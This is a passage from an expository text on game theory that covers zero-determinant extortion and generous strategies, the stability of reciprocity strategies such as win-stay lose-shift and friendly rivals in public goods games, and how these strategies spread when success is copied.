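In a group of four, both numbers are 0.5, so Ana has to use her whole range and has only one average to choose from. In a group of three, she can choose any value from 0.33 to 0.67. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern. With a small *r*, a player can fix the others' average anywhere between the payoff for universal defection and the payoff for universal cooperation. As *r* rises, this range shrinks, first to a single value and then to nothing. (In Pan and colleagues' 2014 version, as in the later one, players keep the money they don't contribute, so universal defection pays 1 instead of 0.)

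### Dilemmas in which one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma an extortioner can do much less. In the four-player version with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, if Ben always volunteers and Cleo and Dev never do, Ana earns 2 by defecting while the other three average 1.67. Since 2 is the highest payoff in the game, she can never get more than 1.2 times their average, and no strategy can enforce a higher factor. The general bound is $s \ge 1 - c/(b(n-1))$ for a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, so the largest extortion factor approaches 1 as the group grows. Equalizers don't exist with three or more players. The slope of a generous strategy must be at least (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1), which also approaches 1, so a single player in a large group can enforce little besides fairness.

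| Group size | Largest extortion factor, public goods game with *r* = 2 | Average payoff one player can fix for the others, same game | Largest extortion factor, volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 only | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.67 | none | 1.14 |
| 8 | 2.33 | none | 1.08 |
| 20 | 2.11 | none | 1.03 |

Govaert and Cao (2019) analyzed the multiplayer snowdrift game, a close relative of the volunteer's dilemma, in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*. Drivers stuck behind a snowdrift each get the benefit *b* once anyone clears it, and those who shovel split the cost *c*. The bound on extortion is the same in both games. But in the snowdrift game, generous players can enforce any slope between 0 and 1 in a group of any size, because sharing the cost makes universal cooperation almost as good as free-riding.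 With five players, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, everyone earns 1.8 if all of them shovel. If Ana stays in her car while at least one other player shovels, her co-players average 1.75. This is below the generous baseline of 1.8, so her defection never puts them above the line.

### Singling out one co-player

All these relations concern the co-players' average. Govaert and Cao allow a player to give some co-players more weight than others, provided the player can see who did what. Ana might hope to use these weights to deal with Dev alone.

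In the four-player public goods game, Ana can't extort Dev or be generous to Dev in this sense. Suppose she wants a straight-line relation between her payoff and Dev's with a slope below 1. If she and Dev defect while Ben and Cleo contribute, she and Dev both earn 1, and the second condition requires a baseline of at least 1. If she and Dev contribute while Ben and Cleo defect, she and Dev both earn 0, and the first condition requires a baseline of at most 0. No baseline satisfies both conditions, because Ben's and Cleo's contributions raise Ana's and Dev's payoffs together whatever Ana does.

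A slope of 1 still works because the baseline drops out. If Ana copies Dev's last move, she contributes as often as Dev does in the long run, and in this game that gives them equal payoffs. She can match a single co-player's payoff this way, but she can't hold that player to a fixed share.

### Games that end

The relations so far hold over an endless game, where the first move has no effect on the average. Govaert and Cao studied groups whose game continues after each round with probability δ and therefore lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. A player's payoff is now the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds. Akin's lemma changes slightly. Let $p_0$ be Ana's probability of contributing in the first round. Then

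$$\text{Ana's average contribution rate} = (1-\delta)\,p_0 + \delta \times \text{(the average response her strategy prescribes)}.$$

The first term is new, and it rules out fair relations altogether. Suppose Ana plays pTFT. If she contributes in the first round and nobody else ever does, she falls behind and never makes up the loss. If she defects in the first round and the others always contribute, she gets ahead and never loses that lead. No first move gives equal payoffs in both cases. Govaert and Cao proved that no memory-one strategy can enforce a slope of 1 in any multiplayer dilemma of finite expected length.

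In practice, little control is lost. With pTFT, the gap between Ana's contribution rate and the others' average rate is at most 1 − δ, so in the public goods game with *c* = 1, her payoff differs from their average payoff by at most the same amount. In a game that lasts 25 rounds on average, that is at most 0.04 per round.

Extortion and generosity survive if the game is long enough. An extortioner must defect in the first round, since a first contribution to a group of defectors would put her below the average for good. A generous player must contribute in the first round. For the public goods game, Govaert and Cao found that both need a δ of at least

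$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{1-(1-s)\,(r - r/n)}{1-(1-s)\,(1 - r/n)}.$$

The formula can be explained with a player who defects in the first round and then plays pTFT. This player contributes δ times as often as the average co-player. If δ is 7/9, this is the four-player extortioner with slope 0.8. If δ is lower, even copying the others in full produces too few contributions, and the co-players end up below the line.

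| Slope in the four-player public goods game, *r* = 2 | Smallest δ | Average length of the game in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 99.5 |

Mild extortion needs a longer game than harsh extortion, because Ana needs time to return nearly all of what the others contribute. Group size has little effect on the required length. With twenty players, a slope of 0.8 needs 4.1 rounds on average instead of 4.5.

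Finite games rule out some equalizers. In the group of four, where Ana needed her whole range, she cannot use an equalizer in any game of finite expected length. With three players, she can still hold the others' average at 0.5 in a game that lasts only two rounds on average. She tosses a coin for her first move and then contributes with a probability equal to the share of co-players who did not.

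In the snowdrift game, a generous player can enforce any slope, but only if the game lasts at least *n* rounds on average. With five players, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the game must last at least six rounds on average for the player to enforce a slope of 0.5.

### Would a longer memory help?

Govaert and Cao's results are for memory-one strategies, which leaves open whether a player who remembers more could enforce the same payoff relations in a shorter game. Dimou and McAvoy proved that this is impossible with two players, because a memory-one strategy can enforce any payoff relation that a more complicated strategy can at the same δ, not only those in which payoffs add up.

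This strategy is not quite a memory-one strategy in the usual sense. Unless payoffs are additive, Ana has to remember both what her opponent did in the last round and the probability with which she herself was going to cooperate. If she cooperated with probability 0.6, she has to remember the 0.6, not just that she cooperated. This one number is enough because all that matters from the past is how far the payoffs have strayed from the target so far, and her current probability can record that.

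Dimou and McAvoy's test for whether Ana can enforce a relation at all is the two-player version of the two conditions at the start of this section, extended to random choices. Ana needs one way of playing that never leaves the opponent below the line and another that never leaves the opponent above it. For games in which each payoff is the sum of a part set by Ana's move and a part set by the opponent's, they also show that the smallest δ is the most the opponent's moves can shift the players away from the line, divided by the most Ana's moves can. If the two amounts are equal, Ana can enforce the relation only in a game that never ends. This happens when she tries to enforce equal payoffs and both players are in identical positions.

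In the conventional prisoner's dilemma, payoffs aren't additive, so a different formula applies. Press and Dyson's threefold extortion requires a δ of at least 9/13, or an average of at least 3.25 rounds. For an extortion factor of 1.1, the minimum average is 27 rounds. Enforcing equal payoffs requires an infinitely repeated game, however much the player remembers.

The result about equality depends on symmetry. Dimou and McAvoy give an example in which Ana can pay 1 to give her partner 3, while the partner can pay 1 to give her 2. Each of Ana's moves shifts the difference in payoffs by 4, and each of her partner's shifts it by 3. Ana can therefore enforce equal payoffs when δ is at least 3/4, or four rounds on average, but her partner can't enforce them at all.

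Their proofs are for two players, but they state that the memory result also holds for a coalition facing the rest of a group, since the others can count as one opponent. A coalition can be a single player. When Ana extorts with slope 0.8, her own contribution shifts the group by 0.9 relative to the line, and her three co-players together can shift it by 0.7. The ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 is 7/9, which equals Govaert and Cao's threshold. A longer memory would not let her extort in a shorter game.

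### More than two moves

Players often choose how much to contribute, not only whether to. In 2016, Alex McAvoy and Christoph Hauert gave a condition for such games between two players. Ana assigns a number to each of her possible moves. She can enforce a payoff relation against any opponent if she can choose these numbers and her responses so that the change in her number from one round to the next always offsets the current round's deviation from the relation. When the only moves are cooperation and defection, this condition reduces to the ZD formula.

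Dimou and McAvoy applied their more general version to a donation game in which a player can give nothing, give up 1 so the partner gains 3, or give up 2.5 so the partner gains 4. The large donation is wasteful because two players who both choose it earn 1.5 each, while two who both choose the small one earn 2 each. With only the small donation available, the game must last 3.5 rounds on average for a player to enforce an extortion factor of 2. With both available, it must last 7, because the opponent can now push the payoffs further from the line the player is enforcing.

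The extra move also limits generosity. A generous player would take 2, the best mutual payoff, as the baseline and fall further short of it than the opponent does. Ana can enforce this relation against any mixture of small donations and defection, but not against an opponent who always makes the large donation. She then receives 4 and can spend at most 2.5, so she earns at least 1.5 and the opponent at most 1.5. This means she can't fall further short of 2 than the opponent does, and the highest baseline she can enforce is 1.5.

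### Errors

The co-players' mistakes don't affect a ZD player's control, because the relation holds whatever they do, even by accident. Ana's own mistakes do matter. Dimou and McAvoy leave noise as an open question and assume that players see each other's moves correctly. For the public goods game, though, Akin's lemma is enough to work out the effect of simple errors.

If Ana makes mistakes at the 5 per cent rate that Pinheiro and colleagues used, her probability of contributing is never below 0.05 or above 0.95. She therefore can't exactly enforce an extortionate, generous or fair relation. An extortioner must be certain to defect after a round in which nobody contributed, a generous player must be certain to contribute after a round in which everyone did, and a fair player must be certain to do both.

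They still enforce a straight-line relation between payoffs, but a different one. With pTFT, Ana now contributes at a rate of 0.05 plus 0.9 times the average rate of the others. If the others always contribute, she contributes in 95 per cent of rounds and earns 1.025 per round, while each of them earns 0.975. If they never contribute, she loses 0.025 per round and each of them gains 0.025. The slope is about 0.9 instead of 1, and payoffs are equal only when the others contribute half the time.

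The same errors lower the extortioner's slope from 0.8 to about 0.74 and raise her baseline from 0 to 0.17. She still beats the average of a fairly cooperative group, and by more than before. But when the others contribute in less than one round in six, she contributes more often than they do and earns less than their average, so she is no longer guaranteed never to fall behind.

Errors in observation have a similar effect. If Ana misreads each co-player's move 5 per cent of the time, independently, the share of contributors she sees is on average 0.05 plus 0.9 times the true share. Because her response changes in equal steps with the number of contributors, only this average matters, and pTFT again gives the line with a slope of about 0.9. In the volunteer's dilemma the steps are unequal, since the first volunteer changes everyone's payoff far more than the others do. Mistaking no volunteers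 for one distorts her response, averaging doesn't correct the distortion, and the payoffs need not lie on any line.

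## Which strategies keep a group cooperating?

When all members of a group use the same strategy, their cooperation can break down in two ways. Someone may find that a different strategy earns more, or someone may defect by accident and set off retaliation that never stops. No one gains by switching if universal use of the strategy is a Nash equilibrium. The strategy must also restore full cooperation after an accidental defection, which several equilibrium strategies fail to do. The examples below use the public goods game with *c* = 1 and, except where *r* varies, *r* = 2, so everyone earns 1 under full cooperation.

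### How generous a group can afford to be

Suppose every member of a group uses the same generous strategy with slope *s*, and then Dev switches to something else. The generous players all end up with the same payoff *x*, while Dev gets *y*. Each of them has *n* − 2 generous co-players and Dev, and enforces the usual relation with the mutual-cooperation payoff *l* as baseline:

$$\frac{(n-2)\,x + y}{n-1} = s\,x + (1-s)\,l, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y - l = \left[(n-1)s-(n-2)\right](x-l).$$

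In a public goods game, no pattern of play gives the group a higher total than full cooperation, so *x* and *y* can't both be above *l*. If the square bracket is positive, *x* and *y* lie on the same side of *l*, which means that Dev cannot gain. If it is negative, they lie on opposite sides, and Dev profits by dragging the others below *l*. The generous strategy is therefore stable only if

$$s \ge \frac{n-2}{n-1}.$$

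To keep a lone defector from profiting, the strategy's slope *s* must be at least 0.67 in a group of four and 0.89 in a group of ten. This minimum does not depend on the multiplication factor, so a more productive public good does not allow a more generous strategy. Hilbe and colleagues also show that, for a given slope, a lone defector profits once the group size *n* exceeds (2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*), which is 6 for a slope of 0.8.

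If Dev never contributes in a group of four with that slope, the other three end up contributing in 46 per cent of rounds. Dev earns 0.69, less than the 1 he gave up. In a group of eight, the other seven contribute in 68 per cent of rounds, and Dev earns 1.20 while they earn 0.51 each. Each of them reacts to seven co-players, and only one of those is Dev. The other six are generous players who have cut back only partly, so nobody cuts back enough to push Dev's earnings below 1.

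### Proportional and threshold versions of Tit-for-Tat

Proportional Tit-for-Tat has slope 1, which makes the square bracket equal to 1 in a group of any size. Dev then earns the same as the others, and since the group's total earnings can't rise, Dev can't gain. The strategy is therefore always stable in the public goods game, but it can't repair errors.

Suppose *K* members of a pTFT group contributed in the last round. Each contribution raises the probability that each of the other *n* − 1 members will contribute next by 1/(*n* − 1), so the expected number of contributors in the next round is again *K*. The actual number varies from round to round until it reaches *n* or 0, where it stays unless someone makes another mistake. If one member of a fully cooperating group of four defects by mistake, three contributors remain, and the group then has a 3/4 chance of returning to full cooperation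 and a 1/4 chance of ending in universal defection.

In a group of *n* players, where *n* is at least three, an accidental defection ends cooperation with probability 1/*n*. Larger groups are more likely to survive each accidental defection but make proportionally more of them, so group size does not change how often cooperation breaks down. If accidental contributions are as common as accidental defections, the group contributes half the time in the long run, however rare mistakes are.

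Threshold Tit-for-Tat cooperates if at least *k* co-players cooperated in the previous round. It supports full cooperation as an equilibrium only when *k* = *n* − 1, because any lower threshold leaves a lone free-rider unpunished. But at that threshold, a single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation in groups of three or more.

### Win-stay lose-shift

WSLS is a deterministic strategy, meaning that all its probabilities are 0 or 1. In 2014 Hilbe and colleagues gave four conditions under which universal use of a deterministic memory-one strategy sustains full cooperation as an equilibrium. They amount to the following:

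1. $p_{C,n-1} = 1$. Players keep contributing after everyone contributed.
2. $p_{C,n-2} = 0$. They stop after one co-player defects.
3. $p_{D,1}$ may be 1 only if $(b_{n-1}+a_0)/2 \le a_{n-1}$.
4. $p_{D,0}$ may be 1 only if $(b_{n-1}+b_0)/2 \le a_{n-1}$.

The list is short because players who use the same deterministic rule and start by cooperating always choose the same action. A deviator therefore faces only groups in which all the others contribute or none do. The third condition covers a deviator who defects once and then restores the others' cooperation by contributing alone. The fourth covers one who defects once and then defects again in a round when everyone else defects too.

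WSLS has $p_{C,n-1} = 1$ and $p_{C,n-2} = 0$, and in a group of three or more $p_{D,1} = 0$, so only the fourth condition can fail. A deviator who defects whenever the others contribute earns *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* in one round and 0 in the next. Comparing the average with the *r* − 1 from steady cooperation shows that WSLS is stable when

$$r \ge \frac{2n}{n+1}.$$

For four players, the lower bound on *r* is 1.6. A deviator would average 0.56 when *r* = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for cooperating, but only 0.75 when *r* = 2, compared with 1 for cooperating. The bound stays below 2 for every group size, so any *r* of 2 or more is enough to sustain cooperation.

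The same formula gives 4/3 for two players, which matches the usual condition that cooperation must give the partner at least twice what the cooperator gives up. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies for the two-player game. Only three of them maintain full cooperation when mistakes are rare, and of those, only WSLS can be an equilibrium.

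Threshold Tit-for-Tat with *k* = *n* − 1 also meets the four conditions, at any *r*, in groups of three or more. After a round in which everyone defects, its players keep defecting, whereas WSLS players start contributing again.

### One mistaken defection

The table follows a group of four in which everyone has been contributing until Dev defects by mistake, and nobody makes another mistake afterwards.

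| Strategy everyone uses | Contributors in the round of the slip | Next round | Round after that | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pTFT | 3 | 3 on average | 3 on average | 4 (probability 3/4) or 0 (probability 1/4) |
| Threshold Tit-for-Tat, *k* = 3 | 3 | 1 (Dev) | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Generous, *s* = 0.8 | 3 | 3.2 on average | 3.4 on average | 4 |

After Dev slips, the WSLS group loses five contributions, Dev's and then everyone's in the next round. The generous group loses 4.5 on average, spread over more rounds. Its members withhold 7/9 as often as their co-players did in the previous round, so each round's expected shortfall is 7/9 of the last.

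Stability limits how forgiving the generous group can be. Suppose each member withholds *w* times as often as the co-players do on average, plus a share ε of rounds through their own slips. The share of contributions missing is then *d* = ε + *wd*, or ε/(1 − *w*). A lower *w* repairs mistakes faster, but it also makes free-riding cheaper. Free-riding is unprofitable only if *w* is at least (*n* − 1)(*n* − *r*)/(*n*(*n* − 2) + *r*), and at that limit the share of contributions missing is

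$$d = \varepsilon\,\frac{n-2+r/n}{r-1}.$$

With *r* = 2 and a 1 per cent error rate, the long-run contribution rates are as follows.

| Group size | Smallest stable slope without errors | Most forgiving stable generous strategy | WSLS | pTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 97.5% | 95.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 91.8% | 89.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 81.9% | 81.2% | 50% |

Generous players do better than win-stay, lose-shift players in small groups, but this advantage almost disappears in groups of twenty. As groups grow, generous players have to copy their co-players' defections more and more closely, until their strategy is nearly proportional tit-for-tat.

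### Strategies that no co-player can beat

WSLS has a weakness that the equilibrium test doesn't detect. If Dev always defects, the WSLS players alternate between all contributing and all defecting. Dev averages 0.75, less than he would get by cooperating, but each of the others averages only 0.25. Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, count this against WSLS, along with its dependence on *r*, which people often can't estimate well.

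An extortioner does not earn less than its co-players' average, but it can still earn less than a free-rider. An unbeatable strategy gives a stronger guarantee, that the player never earns less than any single co-player in the long run. Always defecting (ALLD) is a trivial example. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable Games and Unbeatable Strategies*, found two others that at least allow cooperation.

One such strategy is Imitate-If-Better. A player who earned less than the best-paid co-player in the last round copies that co-player's move, and otherwise repeats their own. Defectors always earn the most in a round of the public goods game, so if Ana uses this strategy, she contributes until someone else defects and then defects forever. She never switches back because no co-player earns more than a defector. Ueda points out that this is the old Trigger strategy. Dev can earn more than Ana in only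 one round, which doesn't affect their average payoffs over an endless game.

The other is threshold Tit-for-Tat with *k* = *n* − 1. In each round, Ana is *c* behind her best-paid co-player if she contributes and someone else doesn't, *c* ahead if she is the only defector, and level otherwise. By Akin's lemma, the share of rounds in which she contributes equals the share in which all her co-players contribute, so she is behind as often as she is ahead. Her average payoff therefore equals the average of the best co-player payoff in each round, so no co-player can average more than she does. Ueda counts this as a ZD strategy in a wider sense, because the relation it enforces involves the highest payoff among the co-players instead of their average.

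Imitation is unbeatable in every game that Ueda calls unexploitable, meaning that any set of available moves includes one that never earns its user less than the highest-earning co-player. Defection is that move in any dilemma that meets the three payoff conditions. Where no such move exists, as in rock-paper-scissors, opponents can keep beating an imitator by cycling through the moves. Ueda proved this for games in which different moves always earn different payoffs.

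Ana might also copy someone who plays the same game in another group. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, found that this kind of imitation is unbeatable only under very limited conditions. A strategy that sometimes explores instead of imitating can be unbeatable in games where pure imitation is not.

Both of Ueda's strategies from 2023 let a single accident end cooperation in a group of three or more.

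### Friendly rivals

Murase and Baek call a strategy a friendly rival if it is unbeatable and returns to full cooperation after rare mistakes. If everyone uses one, nobody gains by switching, whatever the value of *r*, because a deviator can't earn more than the others and the group's total can't exceed that of full cooperation. Murase and Baek also want players who use the strategy to earn more than unconditional cooperators (ALLC), so that ALLC can't gradually spread through the population.

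Two players can restore cooperation if the one who defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation. This is harder in a larger group because the players who punish a defector may mistake each other's punishment for free-riding.

Murase and Baek checked all 1.1 trillion deterministic strategies that remember two rounds in a three-player game. They found 3,483,008 that no co-player can beat, but none of these reliably restores cooperation. The best keep the group at full cooperation only about an eighth of the time. Murase and Baek then extended the memory to three rounds and added rules for repairing pairs of mistakes. This gave them at least 256 "friendly rivals", strategies that no co-player can beat and that reliably restore cooperation.

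They also proved that a friendly rival in a group of *n* must remember at least *n* rounds. A friendly rival in a defecting group can't resume contributing while even one co-player keeps defecting, because that co-player may be a permanent free-rider. It therefore takes at least *n* − 1 simultaneous mistakes to end universal defection. For the group to spend nearly all its time cooperating, ending cooperation must take more mistakes than ending defection, so cooperation must survive any *n* − 1 mistakes. If one player makes all of them in a row, a player who remembers only *n* − 1 rounds has no record of the earlier cooperation.

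Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, gave an explicit strategy for any group size. It generalises their two-player strategy from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) and uses the last 2*n* − 1 rounds. Its five rules are:

1. Cooperate if everyone cooperated in the last round.
2. If the last round of full cooperation is further back but still in memory, and nobody has defected more often than you since then, cooperate. This is how a player accepts punishment.
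3. In the same situation, if somebody has defected more often than you, defect.
4. If no round of full cooperation is left in memory, cooperate if all players but one cooperated in the last round.
5. Otherwise defect.

The first three rules apply only while the players' numbers of defections over the remembered rounds differ by less than *n*.

Suppose Dev defects by mistake in a group of four. In the next round, Ana, Ben and Cleo defect under the third rule, while Dev cooperates under the second. Everyone has then defected once since the last round of full cooperation, so the second rule applies to them all and cooperation resumes. The group loses four contributions, one fewer than with WSLS, and nobody gains an advantage over the others. If Dev slips again during the punishment, he accepts another round. Recovery takes longest when somebody slips each time the group is about to recover.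 With *n* − 1 such slips, each taking two rounds, players have to look back 2(*n* − 1) rounds, plus one for the last round of full cooperation.

If Dev deliberately defects and never stops, he earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. The others always have one fewer defection than he does, so they keep punishing until the last cooperative round drops out of memory and the fifth rule applies.

Murase and Baek verified by computer that the strategy meets all their criteria for groups of two and three. The full check was too large for groups of four, so they simulated games instead. With one mistake in 10,000 moves, groups using the strategy cooperated fully 99.9 per cent of the time with two players, 99.7 per cent with three and 97.8 per cent with four. They also tested whether other strategies could displace it in a population of ten. They randomly drew a billion strategies with the same memory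 length for pairs and five million for groups of three, and none did better than a strategy with no advantage would have. A proof that this holds against every strategy exists only for pairs.

The strategy's main weakness is that it recovers slowly from universal defection. Murase and Baek put the chance of escaping it at about *n*ε<sup>*n*−1</sup> per round, where ε is the error rate. With 1 per cent errors, a group of three needs about 3,300 rounds on average and a group of four about 250,000. Accidents rarely push the group into universal defection, but a free-rider does so easily. If Dev later starts contributing, the other three go on defecting, because the fourth rule requires three contributors and they see only one. The strategy recovers from misread moves only by passing through universal defection, so the same wait applies. The long-run percentages therefore describe games far longer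 than most groups will play.

The strategy is also a poor partner for people who use something else. Against most randomly chosen memory-one players, it behaves much like ALLD.

### What longer memory buys and costs

*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) studies longer-memory versions of WSLS, called all-or-none strategies. With a memory of *k* rounds, a player cooperates only if all the players acted alike in each of those rounds, so a defection leads to *k* rounds of universal defection instead of one under WSLS. *Evolution of cooperation through longer memory*, a summary by ISTA, where Hilbe then worked, reports numerical evidence that these strategies and delayed versions of them are the only stable cooperative ones for pairs who remember two rounds.

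Longer punishment makes cooperation stable when the public good is less productive. A player who defects once and then waits out the punishment gains nothing if *r* is at least *n*(*k* + 1)/(*nk* + 1). For ten players, this threshold is 1.82 with a memory of one round and 1.29 with a memory of three. But the group also punishes accidental defections for longer. At a 1 per cent error rate, ten players contribute about 90 per cent of the time if they remember one round and 73 per cent if they remember three.

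Longer memory also lets players take turns, which is the best outcome in games like the volunteer's dilemma. In Nowak's simulations, deterministic strategies that remember two rounds reached the maximum payoff in every two-player game studied, while those that remember one did not. Stewart and Plotkin found that in small groups a longer memory increases the share of cooperative strategies that can resist invasion (*Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, 2014).

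Good strategies become harder to find as the number of possible strategies grows rapidly. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) concludes that friendly rivals for two players become so rare at longer memories that random mutation is very unlikely to find them, and that pairs have little reason to remember more than three rounds. Four players who remember seven rounds, as the five rules require, can face about 268 million (2<sup>28</sup>) possible histories.

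Murase and Baek's rules require much less, since a player needs only everyone's last move and a tally of each player's defections. But keeping the tallies requires knowing who defected, whereas WSLS and generous players need only the number of contributors, which they can work out from the size of the pot.

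## How do extortion and reciprocity spread when success is copied?

A strategy that would sustain cooperation if everyone used it may never become common, because the first few people to try it do badly. Theorists study how strategies spread by simulating a population whose members play in groups, compare their earnings and copy one another. The same equations can describe animals that inherit their behaviour, where strategies spread through extra offspring instead of copying.

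### The copying process

In their 2015 simulations, Hilbe and colleagues used a population of *N* = 100 in which each individual has one strategy. They repeated the following steps many thousands of times:

1. Groups of *n* form at random and play the infinitely repeated game. A strategy's payoff is its average over all the groups its users might land in.
2. One randomly chosen individual compares this payoff, π, with the payoff π′ of another individual, and copies the other's strategy with probability
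$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}.$$
3. With probability μ, a randomly chosen individual drops their strategy and tries another at random.

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If β is 0, an individual copies with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues used β = 10 and μ = 0.001. An individual then copies someone who earns 0.1 less with probability 0.27, someone who earns the same with probability 0.5, someone who earns 0.1 more with probability 0.73 and someone who earns 0.5 more with probability 0.99.

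When a newcomer earns exactly as much as everyone else, the others copy the newcomer as often as the newcomer copies them, so the new strategy's share of the population changes at random, which biologists call neutral drift. A single such newcomer eventually takes over a population of *N* with probability 1/*N*, here one in a hundred.

Individuals compare payoffs across the whole population, so a player who earns more than the rest of its group may still not be copied. Extortioners who mostly meet one another earn almost nothing.

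### The pattern for pairs

With two players, this weakness keeps extortion from lasting. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two players who use Press and Dyson's threefold extortion get 1 each. An unconditional cooperator who enters a population of such extortioners gets 1.91 in every game. The extortioner it plays gets 3.73, but the others still get 1 from each other, so they copy the cooperator unless the population is tiny.

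Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, worked out how a population of ZD players evolves if it always moves towards the small change in strategy that raises payoff most. In the limit of a very large population, the slope *s* never changes. If it is positive, the baseline payoff rises until everyone is generous, and if it is negative, the baseline falls until the population is close to ALLD. In a finite population of *N* players, the baseline rises only if the slope exceeds 1/(*N* − 1). Threefold extortion, with a slope of 1/3, is therefore stable only in a population of fewer than four.

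Extortion still matters before generosity takes over. ALLD has a negative slope in a pair, so a population of defectors has to acquire a positive slope before it can become generous. Extortioners have a positive slope, and they can drift in among defectors because both earn the mutual-defection payoff. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen tested this by rerunning their simulations without any strategies close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size, even though extortioners earn the lowest possible payoff against each other. In large populations, cooperation almost never started.

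Other two-player studies agree. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can catalyse cooperation but cannot be the outcome of evolution in a single population. It can be the outcome when the two players come from different populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies dominate evolving populations even when players can use any strategy, and that they outperform WSLS in some conditions.

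### A lone newcomer among defectors

For groups, Hilbe and colleagues began with the public goods game with *r* = 2 and *c* = 1 and allowed five strategies: ALLD, ALLC, pTFT, and an extortionate and a generous strategy, each with a slope of 0.8. All five are ZD strategies, so the formula given earlier, $\pi_i = L + \kappa_i(L - l_i)$, gives every payoff. When *r* = 2, ALLD and ALLC have a weight κ of 1 whatever the group size. The extortionate and generous strategies have a weight of 0.18 in a group of four and 0.21 in a group of eight, and pTFT has a weight of 0.

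If a single newcomer with slope *s* and baseline *l* joins a group of defectors, the formula reduces to

$$\hat{\pi} = \left[1-\frac{n}{r+(n-r)\,s}\right] l .$$

The slope is at most 1, so the fraction is at least 1 and the bracket is never positive. A single newcomer therefore cannot earn more than 0, which is what the defectors earn among themselves. Defectors never contribute in return, so the newcomer loses *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) with every contribution.

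Extortioners (*l* = 0) and pTFT players (*s* = 1) never contribute after a round in which nobody else did. A newcomer using either strategy among players who never contribute therefore earns exactly 0 and can enter the population by random drift, whatever the group size. A generous newcomer still contributes occasionally, and loses 0.11 per round in a group of four and 0.18 in a group of eight.

Mistakes break this tie. If defectors contribute by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a pTFT newcomer responds to those contributions and so contributes about twice as often as they do. In a group of four, the extra contributions lower its payoff by 0.005 per round, which hardly changes the probability of copying.

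### The cycle in groups of four

The same formula gives the payoff of a lone newcomer in any other uniform population. The residents' payoff in the table is what they earn in groups without the newcomer, because the population is large enough that hardly any of them meet the newcomer.

| Residents | Newcomer | Residents' payoff | Newcomer's payoff, *n* = 4 | Newcomer's payoff, *n* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
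| ALLD | Extortioner or pTFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | Generous | 0 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Extortioners | Generous | 0 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| pTFT | Generous | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous | ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous | Extortioner | 1 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Generous | ALLD | 1 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Hilbe and colleagues started with a population of defectors playing in groups of four and allowed only ALLD and the generous strategy. Cooperation never emerged, because generous players earn more than defectors only once they make up about 60 per cent of the population, and newcomers who earn less than defectors don't spread to that share.

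Generous players took over when the extortionate strategy was added. Extortioners and defectors earn 0 in any mixture of the two, so the number of extortioners drifts up and down. Once extortioners make up about 70 per cent of a large population, a generous newcomer earns more than 0, because most of its groups contain enough players who respond to its contributions.

A generous player grouped with three extortioners earns 0.12, while each of them earns 0.29. But nearly all the extortioners in the population are in other groups and earn 0, so on average extortioners copy the generous player more often than the generous player copies them. In a large population that contains only these two strategies, generous players earn 0.12 more on average, whatever their share of the population.

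pTFT opens the way to generosity too, and more directly. Hilbe and colleagues give it a baseline of half the mutual-cooperation payoff, which is what an all-pTFT group earns if it contributes half the time. Any group that also contains a defector ends up earning nothing. pTFT players therefore never earn less than defectors, and they earn more as soon as four of them land in the same group. A generous newcomer then pulls such a group up to full cooperation, which pays 1 instead of 0.5.

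When all five strategies were present, the population cycled. Generous players and unconditional cooperators (ALLC) both earn 1 when nobody defects, so ALLC can spread through a generous population by drift. Once about a quarter of the population is ALLC, a defector earns more than 1, spreads, and returns the population to the state where the cycle started.

The order is therefore ALLD, then extortion or pTFT, then generosity, then ALLC, then ALLD again. Two of these steps, the entry of extortioners and of ALLC, can happen by chance alone. Tit-for-Tat, generous Tit-for-Tat and ALLC replace one another in much the same way in the two-player game.

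### How the cycle breaks in groups of eight

In groups of eight, the population settled at either defection or extortion. The table shows that a generous newcomer among extortioners now earns less than they do, so a population that drifts from defection to extortion does not go on to become generous. Even if a population were generous, a defector or an extortioner would earn more than its members.

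Extortioners and pTFT players enter a population of defectors just as easily in groups of eight as in groups of four. A lone generous player still raises the total payoff of a group of extortioners by 1, but in a group of eight this adds only 0.125 per player instead of 0.25, and the generous player falls behind the others by 0.21 instead of 0.18. Generous players can still enter a population of pTFT players, but defectors then displace them.

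Hilbe and colleagues ran the five-strategy simulation for 10 million steps at each group size from three to eight. Generous players were the most common in groups of up to five, while defectors and extortioners were the most common in larger groups. The group size at which this changes depends on the slope of 0.8, because a generous strategy with that slope is unstable with more than six players. Hilbe and colleagues report that using other extortionate and generous strategies would not change the main conclusions.

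### Letting in every memory-one strategy

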